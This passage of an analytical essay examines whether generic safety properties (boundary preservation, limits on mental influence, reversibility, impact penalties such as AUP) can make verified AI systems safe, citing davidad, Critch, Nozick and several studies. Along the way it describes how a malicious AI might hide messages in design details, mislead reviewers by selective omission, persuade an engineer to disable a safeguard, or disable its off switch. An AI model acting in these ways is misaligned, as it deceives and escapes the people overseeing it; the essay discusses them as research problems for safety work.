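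The philosopher Robert Nozick faced the same choice over human rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, however valuable the result would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he based this on the separateness of persons. Someone may accept pain now for a greater benefit later because they will receive that benefit themselves. When one person suffers so that another may gain, the gain doesn't compensate anyone for the suffering, because no larger being experiences both. On this view, the million people may refuse the vaccine.

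Nozick's rights also resemble boundaries in that they mainly forbid certain treatment rather than require help, and they hold before any government or contract exists. According to the encyclopedia entry, Nozick moves without saying so from the claim that costs and benefits don't add up across separate lives to the different claim that imposing a sacrifice wrongs the person who bears it. The argument for boundaries has a similar gap. A Markov blanket around a person would be a fact about cause and effect, and someone could accept that fact and still ask why a machine ought to respect the blanket.

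### The surgeon

In davidad's example, a surgeon's scalpel crosses the skin just as a murderer's knife would, so the specification has to account for consent. Nozick's theory does, since it allows people to waive their rights. For example, someone who agrees to a boxing match waives the right not to be punched during the match.

Critch's post contains the beginnings of a formal equivalent. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch does not count this as a violation because Bailey's decision-making keeps working and causes the membrane to open.

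Surgery doesn't fit this account well, because a patient under general anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. The permission comes from a decision made hours or weeks earlier, so the specification needs a record of what the patient agreed to and a rule for when the agreement lapses. It also has to settle whether the consent covers another tumour that the surgeon finds. A patient whom a machine had deceived about the diagnosis would also have agreed, with their decision-making intact and their senses working normally. Some patients, such as small children and people with advanced dementia, cannot decide for themselves.

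"Boundary protocols" are meant to deal with such cases. Lakin and davidad describe Critch's vision of them as rules that an agent could follow to make all its cooperation with other agents safe. davidad thinks they would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries, but in February 2024 he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details. Even if someone works them out, a protocol could only establish what follows from valid consent. Legislatures, courts and medical ethicists decide how old, how well informed and how free from pressure a patient has to be for consent to be valid, and their answers differ from country to country.

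### Whose boundaries count

A bacterium fits Critch's definition about as well as anything does, since it has a membrane, takes things in through channels, and acts to keep itself alive. If every living system counts, a course of antibiotics destroys billions of boundaries. Removing a tumour also violates many boundaries, even with the patient's consent, because tumour cells have membranes too.

davidad's list puts human boundaries first and gives the rest at most some protection. Hardly anyone would object to putting people ahead of bacteria. But "some protection" has to become a number before a verifier can use it, and people disagree sharply about the number for a pig. Nozick's argument leaves the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* observes that most animals also have separate existences and asks whether they have rights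 too.

Nations and institutions are harder to handle than animals because they contain people, whose boundaries can conflict with theirs. If a government besieges one of its own cities, outsiders can't protect the residents without crossing the nation's boundary. Critch's definition covers both cell membranes and national borders but doesn't rank them. Leaving nations and institutions off the list avoids such conflicts, but then a coup that physically harmed nobody wouldn't count as a boundary violation.

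Boundaries also form and fade. A commenter on davidad's dialogue asks when a fetus or baby gets a boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary depends on continued metabolism. Another commenter, on Critch's post, asks about someone who gradually loses agency over years of dying. A measure could track such changes by degrees, but someone would still have to decide when another person may make choices for the patient.

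davidad doesn't expect a formula to pick out the right entities unaided. His main plan is for humans to take part in deciding which objects the world model contains, with the identification of bounded entities perhaps as a layer of interpretation on top. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that the drafters answer the moral question before the verifier starts work.

### Breath, alcohol and land

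The commenter who asked about euthanasia also wonders which toxins one person may give another, and how much. A limit of zero would prevent people from sharing a room, because everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and others breathe some of it in. A limit in bits would not help, because bits don't measure toxicity. Many countries cap carbon dioxide in workplaces at 5,000 parts per million, averaged over a working day. To set such a cap, experts study how the gas affects people, and then somebody decides how much of the effect is acceptable.

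A more generic rule might forbid the system from exposing anyone to more of a substance than they would have encountered if the system had done nothing. This would allow ordinary breathing, but it would ban a delivery robot whose tyres shed a few grains of rubber. To permit the robot, the drafters would have to allow a small excess, and so would still need a threshold.

With alcohol, even a good threshold isn't enough. Giving a guest the vodka they asked for is hospitable, but slipping the same amount into their orange juice is assault. The alcohol enters the body the same way in both cases, but the guest's knowledge and wishes differ. The commenter found it hard to think of one compelling rule for all such cases but acknowledged that this might reflect their own limits.

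Property boundaries depend much more obviously on convention. In Sweden the public may walk across most uncultivated private land, while the same walk would be trespass in many other countries, and this difference can't be detected from the land itself. The same commenter proposes that people use existing law and custom to choose among possible boundaries. Drafters could then adopt protections that societies already recognise. But the specification would also inherit every injustice in those laws, and whoever can change the law could move the boundary.

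Some supporters of the theory would rather not count property as a boundary. One of them, replying to Critch's post, would not call anything a boundary if somebody had to set or establish it. That keeps the concept objective, but a system could then take over every farm on Earth without crossing a boundary. Nozick couldn't derive property rights from bodily rights alone either, so he added a separate theory of how people justly come to own things.

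Critch hopes that boundaries are less arbitrary than these cases suggest. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everybody, so he conjectures that groups of very different agents will tend to settle on respect for boundaries as a shared norm. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find. The conjecture is most plausible for bodily boundaries, since nearly all human societies have some rule against stabbing or poisoning a stranger, while their rules about land vary widely. Another commenter suggests that people could ask which boundaries would serve their goals in the circumstances, rather than taking boundaries as given and asking how to cooperate around them. For example, two people locked in a tiny closet cannot insist on personal space.

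These disputes often matter little for preventing catastrophe. A pandemic that kills a hundred million people far exceeds any reasonable threshold. Drafters could answer many of the hard questions cautiously, for example by forbidding the system to perform any surgery and setting very low limits for toxins. They would lose some useful applications but keep the protection against mass violence. The choice between restraint and active protection is harder to avoid, because it determines whether the system may use force on a large scale.

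### Power that stays unused

Caution about thresholds doesn't help against a system that never crosses anyone's boundary but could do so whenever it chose.

Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether the power to interfere with people limits their freedom even when it isn't used. On one view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with a well-meaning slave owner who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is non-interference, the slaves have a good deal of freedom, and a slave who learns to humour the master becomes freer as the interference declines. Republicans find this absurd because the master could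 still whip them at any moment. Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a power that can compel people to pay one penny can also compel them to pay their last.

Boundary preservation is a non-interference property. A system that controls a country's electricity supply, weapons and communications but uses none of them against anybody has zero infiltration, the same as a system with no such power.

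A better formula for infiltration would not solve the problem, because the features in davidad's hypothesis are functions of trajectories and so depend only on what happens. Two systems can produce the same trajectory even though only one of them could have killed everybody, and any function of trajectories gives both the same score. Drafters could write a separate property against visible means of domination, such as stockpiles of weapons, but a system might dominate people just by doing a job they depend on. For example, if it grew all the food, it could starve them by stopping work.

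Some philosophers object that non-domination is just an obscure name for secure non-interference. The objection applies fairly well to guaranteed-safe AI, because people seem to have all the security they could want if a verifier has shown that the chance of interference is below one in a billion. The philosopher Philip Pettit replies that slaves with an exceptionally kind master are also fairly secure, but he is still their master. On the republican view, the remedy is to reduce his power or their dependence on him, not to improve his character.

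Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's argument to a friendly superintelligence, which he thinks would dominate humanity even if it never wished to do harm. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same argument would apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could also interfere with people's choices and whom they could neither control nor overthrow. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. The comparison has some force against the idea that domination is always bad. It offers less reassurance about a verified machine, because Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas a verifier establishes a system's restraint only for a stated period and relative to a world model that may be wrong.

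Whether a verified system dominates people depends on what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. A published specification with a checkable proof comes close to this ideal, perhaps closer than most governments. But the rules must also hold up under a wide range of changed circumstances, and a proof may fail if they change in ways the model leaves out.

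On the democratic account, the people affected must control the power themselves. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads. Bob interferes with Andrea when he refuses her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow. People living under a verified system would be in Andrea's position only if they could still amend the specification or switch the system off. Being able to read the specification wouldn't give them that control.

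The democratic account of boundaries is the relevant one for a list of safety properties meant to prevent existential catastrophe, because permanent disempowerment is the loss of democratic control. A system could go fifty years without touching anyone's body while keeping the power to defeat any attempt to replace it. If nobody tried to replace it, it would never cross a boundary. Drafters could require that people remain able to stop the system, but a verifier could not check this by looking at the expected course of events, in which nobody tries. It would have to examine the branches of the world model in which people do try, and show that they succeed.

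## Harm through information

A system that only sends text has zero infiltration, even if the text leads people to carry out a catastrophe. It can also easily satisfy other generic properties, since it uses little energy and takes no physical action.

Text can lead to catastrophe by changing what people believe or want. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult might, over some years, persuade the citizens of two nuclear powers that the other side can never be trusted. Text can also give people new abilities, such as a working method for making a virus deadlier, which somebody who already wanted to kill may then use. Wei Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, an online list of ways AI could lead to disaster, includes both kinds of harm. In one entry, persuasion tools damage collective reasoning so badly that humanity stumbles into a disastrous end, and in another, research tools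 make weapons of mass destruction drastically cheaper.

### Specifying the wrong kind of influence

Dai raised the persuasion case in the comments on davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). One catastrophe he had in mind was that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", where memetic warfare means fighting with ideas that spread from person to person. He thought this was one of the hardest catastrophes to specify. Checking whether an AI's argument is misleading people would seem to require either a specification of human values or a complete theory of good philosophical reasoning.

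davidad replied that his system would never argue about values. It would submit only a plan with its proof, and people would settle the questions of value earlier, while drafting, with help from AI assistants no smarter than humans. Two further provisions should steer the search away from plans that involve propaganda. The specification would penalise a plan for making the world diverge from the do-nothing baseline. By itself this would reward a system for holding people to their predicted behaviour. davidad therefore wants the world model to be largely agnostic about what people will do, giving a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Since there would then be no definite prediction to hold people to, he expects that the best way to limit divergence would be to leave them alone.

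Dai could not see how this would work. Anything useful the system does will have side effects on people's lives. The penalty has to permit those effects and still forbid propaganda, and davidad had not defined a measure of divergence that does both.

The agnostic model also has difficulty with messages. Suppose the system is about to tell drivers that a bridge is closed. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, the drivers might panic and crash, so a cautious verifier must block the message. If the model gives wording no effect on what people do, the verifier will also pass a message designed to start a riot. To distinguish the two messages, the model has to represent how people respond to language, but the same knowledge would help someone write dangerous propaganda. davidad warns that a misuser could build a detailed model of how human nervous systems react to words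 and use it to generate persuasive arguments.

In 2024 a critic returned to the problem in a comment on the online announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). The critic thought that researchers could probably formalise boundaries, but that boundaries were clearly insufficient because they cannot allow desirable mental influences while excluding undesirable ones. The critic proposed mental influence as an early test of the whole approach, asking what specification would allow an AI to change someone's ideas radically but not to drive them insane, and why anyone should expect to find it.

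davidad did not offer one. He answered that, until researchers solve ambitious value alignment, highly capable systems should have no mental influence on people except through the achievement of agreed goals in the world. He applied this to systems at ASL-4 and above, a high tier on the scale that the AI company Anthropic uses to match safeguards to dangerous capabilities. His example was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and that speak to people only through a highly structured script.

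### What the script still lets through

A script of sixteen fixed sentences can convey at most 4 bits per message, since log₂ 16 = 4. Sentences like "please step back" and "installation complete" seem very unlikely to convert a population to any cause, in any order. Limiting the solar robots to such a script is a large gain in safety, because people can read all sixteen sentences and consider how a listener might react to each.

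The script's small number of bits doesn't make it safe, though. A missile warning system might have only two messages, "launch detected" and "no launch detected", and sending the wrong one could start a nuclear war. Drafters can tell a harmless script from a dangerous one only by knowing what the sentences mean to the people who hear them. "Speak only from a fixed script" is a generic property, but its safety depends on the script somebody has written for the particular deployment.

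The other half of davidad's answer, the condition on indirect influence, can be put in symbols. Let O be the system's outputs, G the agreed goals as the system achieves them, and M the mental states of the people affected. Outputs then affect minds only through the goals if

P(M | G, O) = P(M | G).

The achieved goals would form a kind of Markov blanket between the system and people's minds. As with skin, the blanket's usefulness depends on how much detail it contains. If G records only whether a roof has panels, the robots will constantly violate the condition, because residents can also see how neatly the robots worked. If G records every detail of the installation, the condition holds, but the details can carry a message. For example, if each of 1,000 panels could go on its roof in either of two orientations, the layout could encode 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary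 text.

davidad pointed out this danger himself. A malicious system might hide messages in irrelevant details of designs that it then proves safe. He proposed a training objective that would penalise complicated designs and heavily biased choices among equally complicated ones, which should push the panels towards a simple or random arrangement. He also hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025, modelled on work with "sleeper agents", models in which researchers deliberately plant hidden bad behaviour.

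The critic still worried about a malicious superintelligence that could manipulate people only indirectly. Even if the complexity penalty stopped hidden messages, it might not stop other methods, such as strategically leaving information out. A report on a proposed dam, for example, could describe its benefits accurately and omit the fault line beneath it. The omission makes the report shorter, so the penalty would hardly discourage it. The critic thought that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity would be very hard, but expected systems at this level to be capable of many very hard things. A good result from the experiment would support only the claim that "we haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe", which is not a guarantee of safety.

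A penalty on length does protect against very long harmful messages. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes limiting the complexity of plans so that a system cannot smuggle out a message big enough to contain another superintelligence. Such a message would presumably be enormous, but a note that persuades one engineer to disable a safeguard might be fifty words long. A limit that reliably stops the enormous message could easily miss the note.

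davidad's answer still improves the guarantee considerably. It replaces a question nobody can answer, which changes of mind are good ones, with restrictions that engineers can mostly check. The price is that the guarantee no longer covers general-purpose assistants. davidad accepts this, saying that ambitious value alignment seems to be a prerequisite for safe general-purpose chatbots at that level. He thinks world-changing economic growth is possible without giving people direct access to such systems, because institutions could agree on specifications for narrow deployments instead. That may be true, but it would not protect anyone from a general-purpose chatbot that somebody else releases. The critic added that filtering out unforeseen harm will also filter out unforeseen help. A doctor who asks a scripted machine about a strange rash will get no answer unless the drafters thought of rashes.

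davidad also concedes that jobs like installing solar panels fall short of ending the acute risk period. His larger plan needs more communication than the script permits. The AI drafting tools in davidad's original architecture and the reports for its final review are all channels for selective omission, and they lead directly to the people who write or approve the specification.

### How persuasive current systems are

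The best evidence on whether a human-level assistant would be a safe adviser comes from text conversations about British politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy stances. They then chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

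| Human persuaders | Their effect over control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy stances, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

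Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the data don't show why persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive.

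These results suggest that drafters could limit how much text the system may send in a given time, a generic property that requires no theory of manipulation. But this would only reduce an AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, who can still change people's opinions, and the AI, unlike the debater, could hold ten million conversations at once. A limit on total output across all conversations would address that, but would make the system useless to most of its users.

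A rule against false statements would have limited effect, because a persuader could still send dozens of true claims that all favour the same side. The number of all claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that persuaders gain from volume whether or not their claims are true. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

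The AI could also persuade people to act. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

None of this is close to driving humanity insane. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity appeals, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. An assistant that someone consults every day could renew its influence before it fades.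 The experiments did not test years of conversation with a trusted assistant, which is the case that matters for catastrophe.

The findings weaken davidad's reply to Dai. He wanted assistants no smarter than humans to help with drafting, presumably because people could resist their influence. One of the AI persuaders was ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, which few people would call smarter than humans overall. A system can evidently be ordinary in many respects and still persuade better than nearly anyone on the drafting committee. The risk is smaller than the experiments might suggest, because the researchers instructed their systems to persuade and a drafting assistant would have no such instruction. But the proposal can't rely on limiting assistants to human-level general intelligence to keep the drafters independent.

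### Definitions of manipulation

Closing the channel would be unnecessary if drafters could define the bad kind of influence and forbid only that. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines one kind, deception, using causal models of games between agents. Under its definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not itself believe. This covers the dam report, because its omission is meant to make readers believe that the site is safe. It doesn't cover changes in what people want, because a desire is neither true nor false. For example, a person could come to hate a neighbouring country without acquiring any false beliefs.

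*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) also covers changes to people's desires. It defines a system as manipulative if the system acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. This excludes open propaganda, though openness may not weaken propaganda much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The definition also counts some kind acts as manipulation, such as a secret plan to get a friend to enjoy exercise.

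Both definitions are generic because neither mentions a domain. To apply them, a verifier would need a world model that includes people's beliefs and desires, and a formal account of what the system intends. Neither definition would satisfy the critic, who wanted to permit radical changes of mind and exclude only the terrible ones.

A more direct test would be to ask the people affected whether they endorse the change. Imagine one woman who joins a cult after long conversations with an AI, and another who leaves the same cult after equally long conversations. Each would have rejected the change beforehand, and each is grateful for it afterwards. A specification that relies on their earlier judgment forbids both changes, and one that relies on their later judgment permits both. Drafters could distinguish the two cases by asking what each woman would endorse if she knew more and reasoned better,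 but that is coherent extrapolated volition for one person, which the short list was supposed to make unnecessary. Dai's suspicion that the problem requires a full account of values looks right, at least if people are to keep talking with the AI.

### Dangerous designs

The second kind of catastrophe involves no manipulation. If a terrorist asks an AI how to make a virus deadlier and gets a correct answer, he has acquired true beliefs openly and at his request. He would endorse the conversation both before and after having it.

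A specification could cover this case by counting the deaths that follow from an answer, relative to the do-nothing baseline, but the bound would have to apply to all of a system's answers together. Suppose ten million people ask about growing viruses, one in a million of them wants to cause a pandemic, and one in a hundred of those would succeed with the answer. The chance that a given answer leads to a pandemic is only one in a hundred million, but the chance of at least one pandemic across all ten million answers is about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. A verifier can't derive them from biology, because they depend on how many people want to commit mass murder and how competent they are.

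Drafters could try a generically worded rule, such as "never increase anyone's ability to kill a large number of people". Taken literally, this would prohibit sharing a microbiology textbook or a laboratory method that vaccine makers need, because both slightly increase that ability. The drafters would have to say how much of an increase is too much, and for that they would need to know which steps in making a weapon are hard.

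Science already explains much of how physical designs cause harm, which gives them one advantage over persuasion. In the discussion beneath the 2024 announcement, a defender of guaranteed-safe AI argued that a sufficiently detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. A verifier with such a model could check the output of a drug-design system, even if the model left out much of what the system had learned. This is much more promising than trying to prove that an essay will not mislead its readers. But someone with access to the model could use it to look for poisons, so the people running the verifier would have to guard it as carefully as the drug-design system.

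Whether a design's use is fixed also matters. If a system may produce only roof layouts for solar panels, and the same company's robots install them, the verifier can examine what those robots will do. If the system publishes a chemical process for anyone to use, the verifier has to consider every use people might find for it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends checking every output before release. That check is much stronger protection for roof layouts than for published knowledge, which people can copy and combine with other knowledge long afterward.

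davidad treats deliberate misuse mainly as a matter for governance. He expects it to become catastrophic at a lower level of technology than accidents do, and so to need solving sooner. His remedy is an effectively global limit on computing power, with monitoring to enforce it. This fits a superintelligence that needs a vast data centre, but the entry on Dai's list concerns narrow AI, and a specialised tool for designing proteins or chemicals might run on far less hardware than any such limit would catch. Governments could still intervene when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical object, for instance by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, whichever tool produced the sequence.

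## Reversibility, low impact and resource limits

A system can drain a river or wreck a power grid without touching anyone's body. Boundary preservation permits both, so drafters need other generic properties to forbid them without mentioning rivers or grids. The usual candidates are that people can undo whatever the system does, that its actions change little compared with doing nothing, and that it stays within a fixed budget of energy, money and computing power.

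### A literal ban on irreversible change

Taken literally, reversibility means that a system must never make its starting state unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this rule would stop a robot from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. It would also forbid cutting hair, burning fuel or telling someone the football score. In a sufficiently detailed world model, every action is irreversible, since even a robot that crosses a room and comes back leaves behind some heat and a little rubber.

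Drafters could replace the ban with a penalty for making the starting state unreachable. But this penalty reaches its maximum when the robot breaks the first vase, so the robot could break ninety-nine more without increasing it. A workable property has to measure how much an action makes unreachable.

### Two measures of impact

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which compares what the system can still reach after an action with what it could have reached otherwise. Let reach(s, x) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from state s to state x, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If there is no route, reach(s, x) is 0. (Where chance plays a part, it is the expected value under the best strategy.) If s is the current state, b is the baseline with which to compare it, and the world has n states, the penalty is

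RR(s, b) = (1/n) Σₓ max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x)).

This is the average loss of reachability over all states. Making one state easier to reach doesn't compensate for losing another.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, gives the system its real task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the system could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

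penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The system maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s). The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and a larger λ makes the system more cautious.

Suppose a crate blocks a corridor. A robot can push it into an alcove and later push it back, or push it into a corner, where it will stay for ever. The three states are the crate's three possible places, each push takes one step, and γ is 0.9. From the corridor, the reachabilities of corridor, alcove and corner are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From the alcove they are 0.9, 1 and 0.81, and from the corner they are 0, 0 and 1. Doing nothing leaves the crate in the corridor, so

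RR(alcove) = (0.1 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.063

RR(corner) = (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.633.

Suppose AUP has one auxiliary goal for each place, which gives one point for every step the crate spends there. For the corridor goal, doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Pushing the crate into the corner is worth only the 1 point for the current step, so this goal adds 9 to the penalty. With the other two goals included, the total penalty is 18 for pushing the crate into the corner and 2.61 for pushing it into the alcove. The scale is 26.2.

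| Action | Task reward | Relative reachability | AUP penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push into the alcove | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| Push into the corner | 1 | 0.633 | 0.69 |

I have assumed that the corner is slightly quicker and so earns slightly more.

The robot takes the corner if λ is below about 0.17, the alcove if λ is between 0.17 and 9, and neither if λ is higher.

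A verifier can't use λ in this way, because a large enough reward would outweigh any penalty. This trade-off lets the robot break eggs to make an omelette, but it would also let a system cause a catastrophe if the task were valuable enough. A specification needs a fixed ceiling on the penalty, such as 0.5 here, which somebody has to choose.

Someone also has to choose what the penalty counts. For example, a room might contain one person, who is alive or dead, and one light switch, which is up or down and which a robot can permanently glue in place. The room has eight possible states, since the switch is also either glued or not, and with γ = 1 the robot can initially reach all of them. If it kills the person, four remain reachable, so the penalty is 4/8. If it glues the switch, only two remain reachable, so the penalty is 6/8, higher than for killing the person.

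Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. In AUP, the choice of auxiliary goals serves the same purpose. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could stop a simulated robot from wedging a crate in a corner. They take this as evidence that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the right one. But the simulation contained little besides the crate, so the result may not carry over to a world with billions of objects. In such a world, drafters would need to weight a life far above a light switch, and people who disagree about values may disagree about many of the other weights.

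### The choice of baseline

The baseline matters as much as the formula. The obvious baseline is the starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues tested in a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated robot moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the robot headed for a goal elsewhere. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt. On a larger scale, a system with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from having children or felling trees.

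The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the system had never acted. Measuring impact against it removes the robot's reason to interfere with the customer, who would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot may keep incurring a penalty for as long as the vase survives. In the gridworld, robots with several versions of the penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A medical system could similarly cure a patient and then kill him, because he would have died without treatment.

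In reply to Dai, davidad proposed penalising a plan for making the world diverge from the do-nothing baseline. If all divergence counts, the penalty discourages lasting good effects too. Ammann's version counts only harmful outcomes, so curing a patient incurs no penalty, but the drafters must then define harm.

Turner and colleagues use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the next baseline, so breaking it would bring a new penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline but penalises only negative effects.

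However, doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If doing nothing is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. A controller that keeps a power grid running has the same problem on a larger scale. If the baseline is a blackout, the controller can do a great deal of damage before the outcome is worse than the baseline. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline for the car, but it is specific to driving, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines are hard to define independently of the task.

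### Power and whose options count

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because a system that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In their gridworld, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent trained with full AUP left it alone.

AUP has an advantage over boundary preservation, which permits a system to hold power it doesn't use. AUP penalises a system for gaining such power, because Q-values depend on what the system could do next, including actions it never takes. For example, control of a country's weapons and electricity would make a system better able to achieve almost any goal, so AUP would penalise it for acquiring that control.

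The penalty still misses two kinds of power. With a stepwise baseline, a system is not penalized for power it already has, so if a company puts an AI in charge of a national grid, the AI incurs no penalty for that control. The formula also counts only the system's own abilities, a limitation that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes in both AUP and related methods. If a system locked every parliament in the world and kept the keys, its reachability would barely fall, because it could reopen the doors within a minute, even though the people outside would have lost their governments.

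Drafters could instead calculate which states people could reach with the means they have. The locked parliaments would then count as a serious loss. The verifier would then need a model of what people can do together, including whether they could overcome a system that resisted them.

Low impact also conflicts with davidad's larger goal of ending the acute risk period, because an impact limit low enough to rule out most catastrophes would probably rule out a change that large too. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point on a smaller scale, that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses does.

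### From gridworlds to software agents

The successes of relative reachability and AUP described so far all come from gridworlds, where many of the simulated robots had perfect models of the board. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. Twenty light switches have about a million possible states and so about a trillion pairs, which already take a lot of computation to compare. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that impact measures generally require observable states, whereas advanced agents may work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely.

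Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the idea to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace Q-values with scores from weaker AI overseers and adjust the level of caution after observed failures, but they say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This limitation is serious here because nobody could adjust the level of caution after human extinction.

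*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents that use software tools by how reversible they are. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the party responsible can already restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing a document fails the last condition, because deleting it doesn't make its readers forget it. Requiring reversibility could therefore rule out releasing a dangerous design, which boundary preservation permits, but it would also rule out publishing harmless material such as a cake recipe.

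Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery on small synthetic text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever another writer had added in the meantime, which is the same problem the starting-state baseline has. A procedure that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

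Even classifying single actions proved difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. They caution that the match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because some of the disagreement was about who would perform the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. A specification for a verifier would have to settle both points.

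Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested how vetoing hard-to-reverse actions affects task performance. Their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, scores the sequence by its least reversible step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. In simulated customer-service tasks with six AI models and three kinds of business, the veto raised the average task reward in only eight of eighteen combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but stronger models often did worse. For example, the best model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues warn that reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, but the results suggest that a strict reversibility rule can reduce performance considerably even when the worst outcome is a mistaken booking.

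A better model may not reduce this burden. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the unavoidable burden of irreversible actions falls only when people change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order. Drafters could apply this by requiring a bank to hold large payments for a day, instead of asking a verifier to predict which payments somebody will regret. The approach would not work for a virus, because nobody can add a way to cancel it.

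### Effects that appear later

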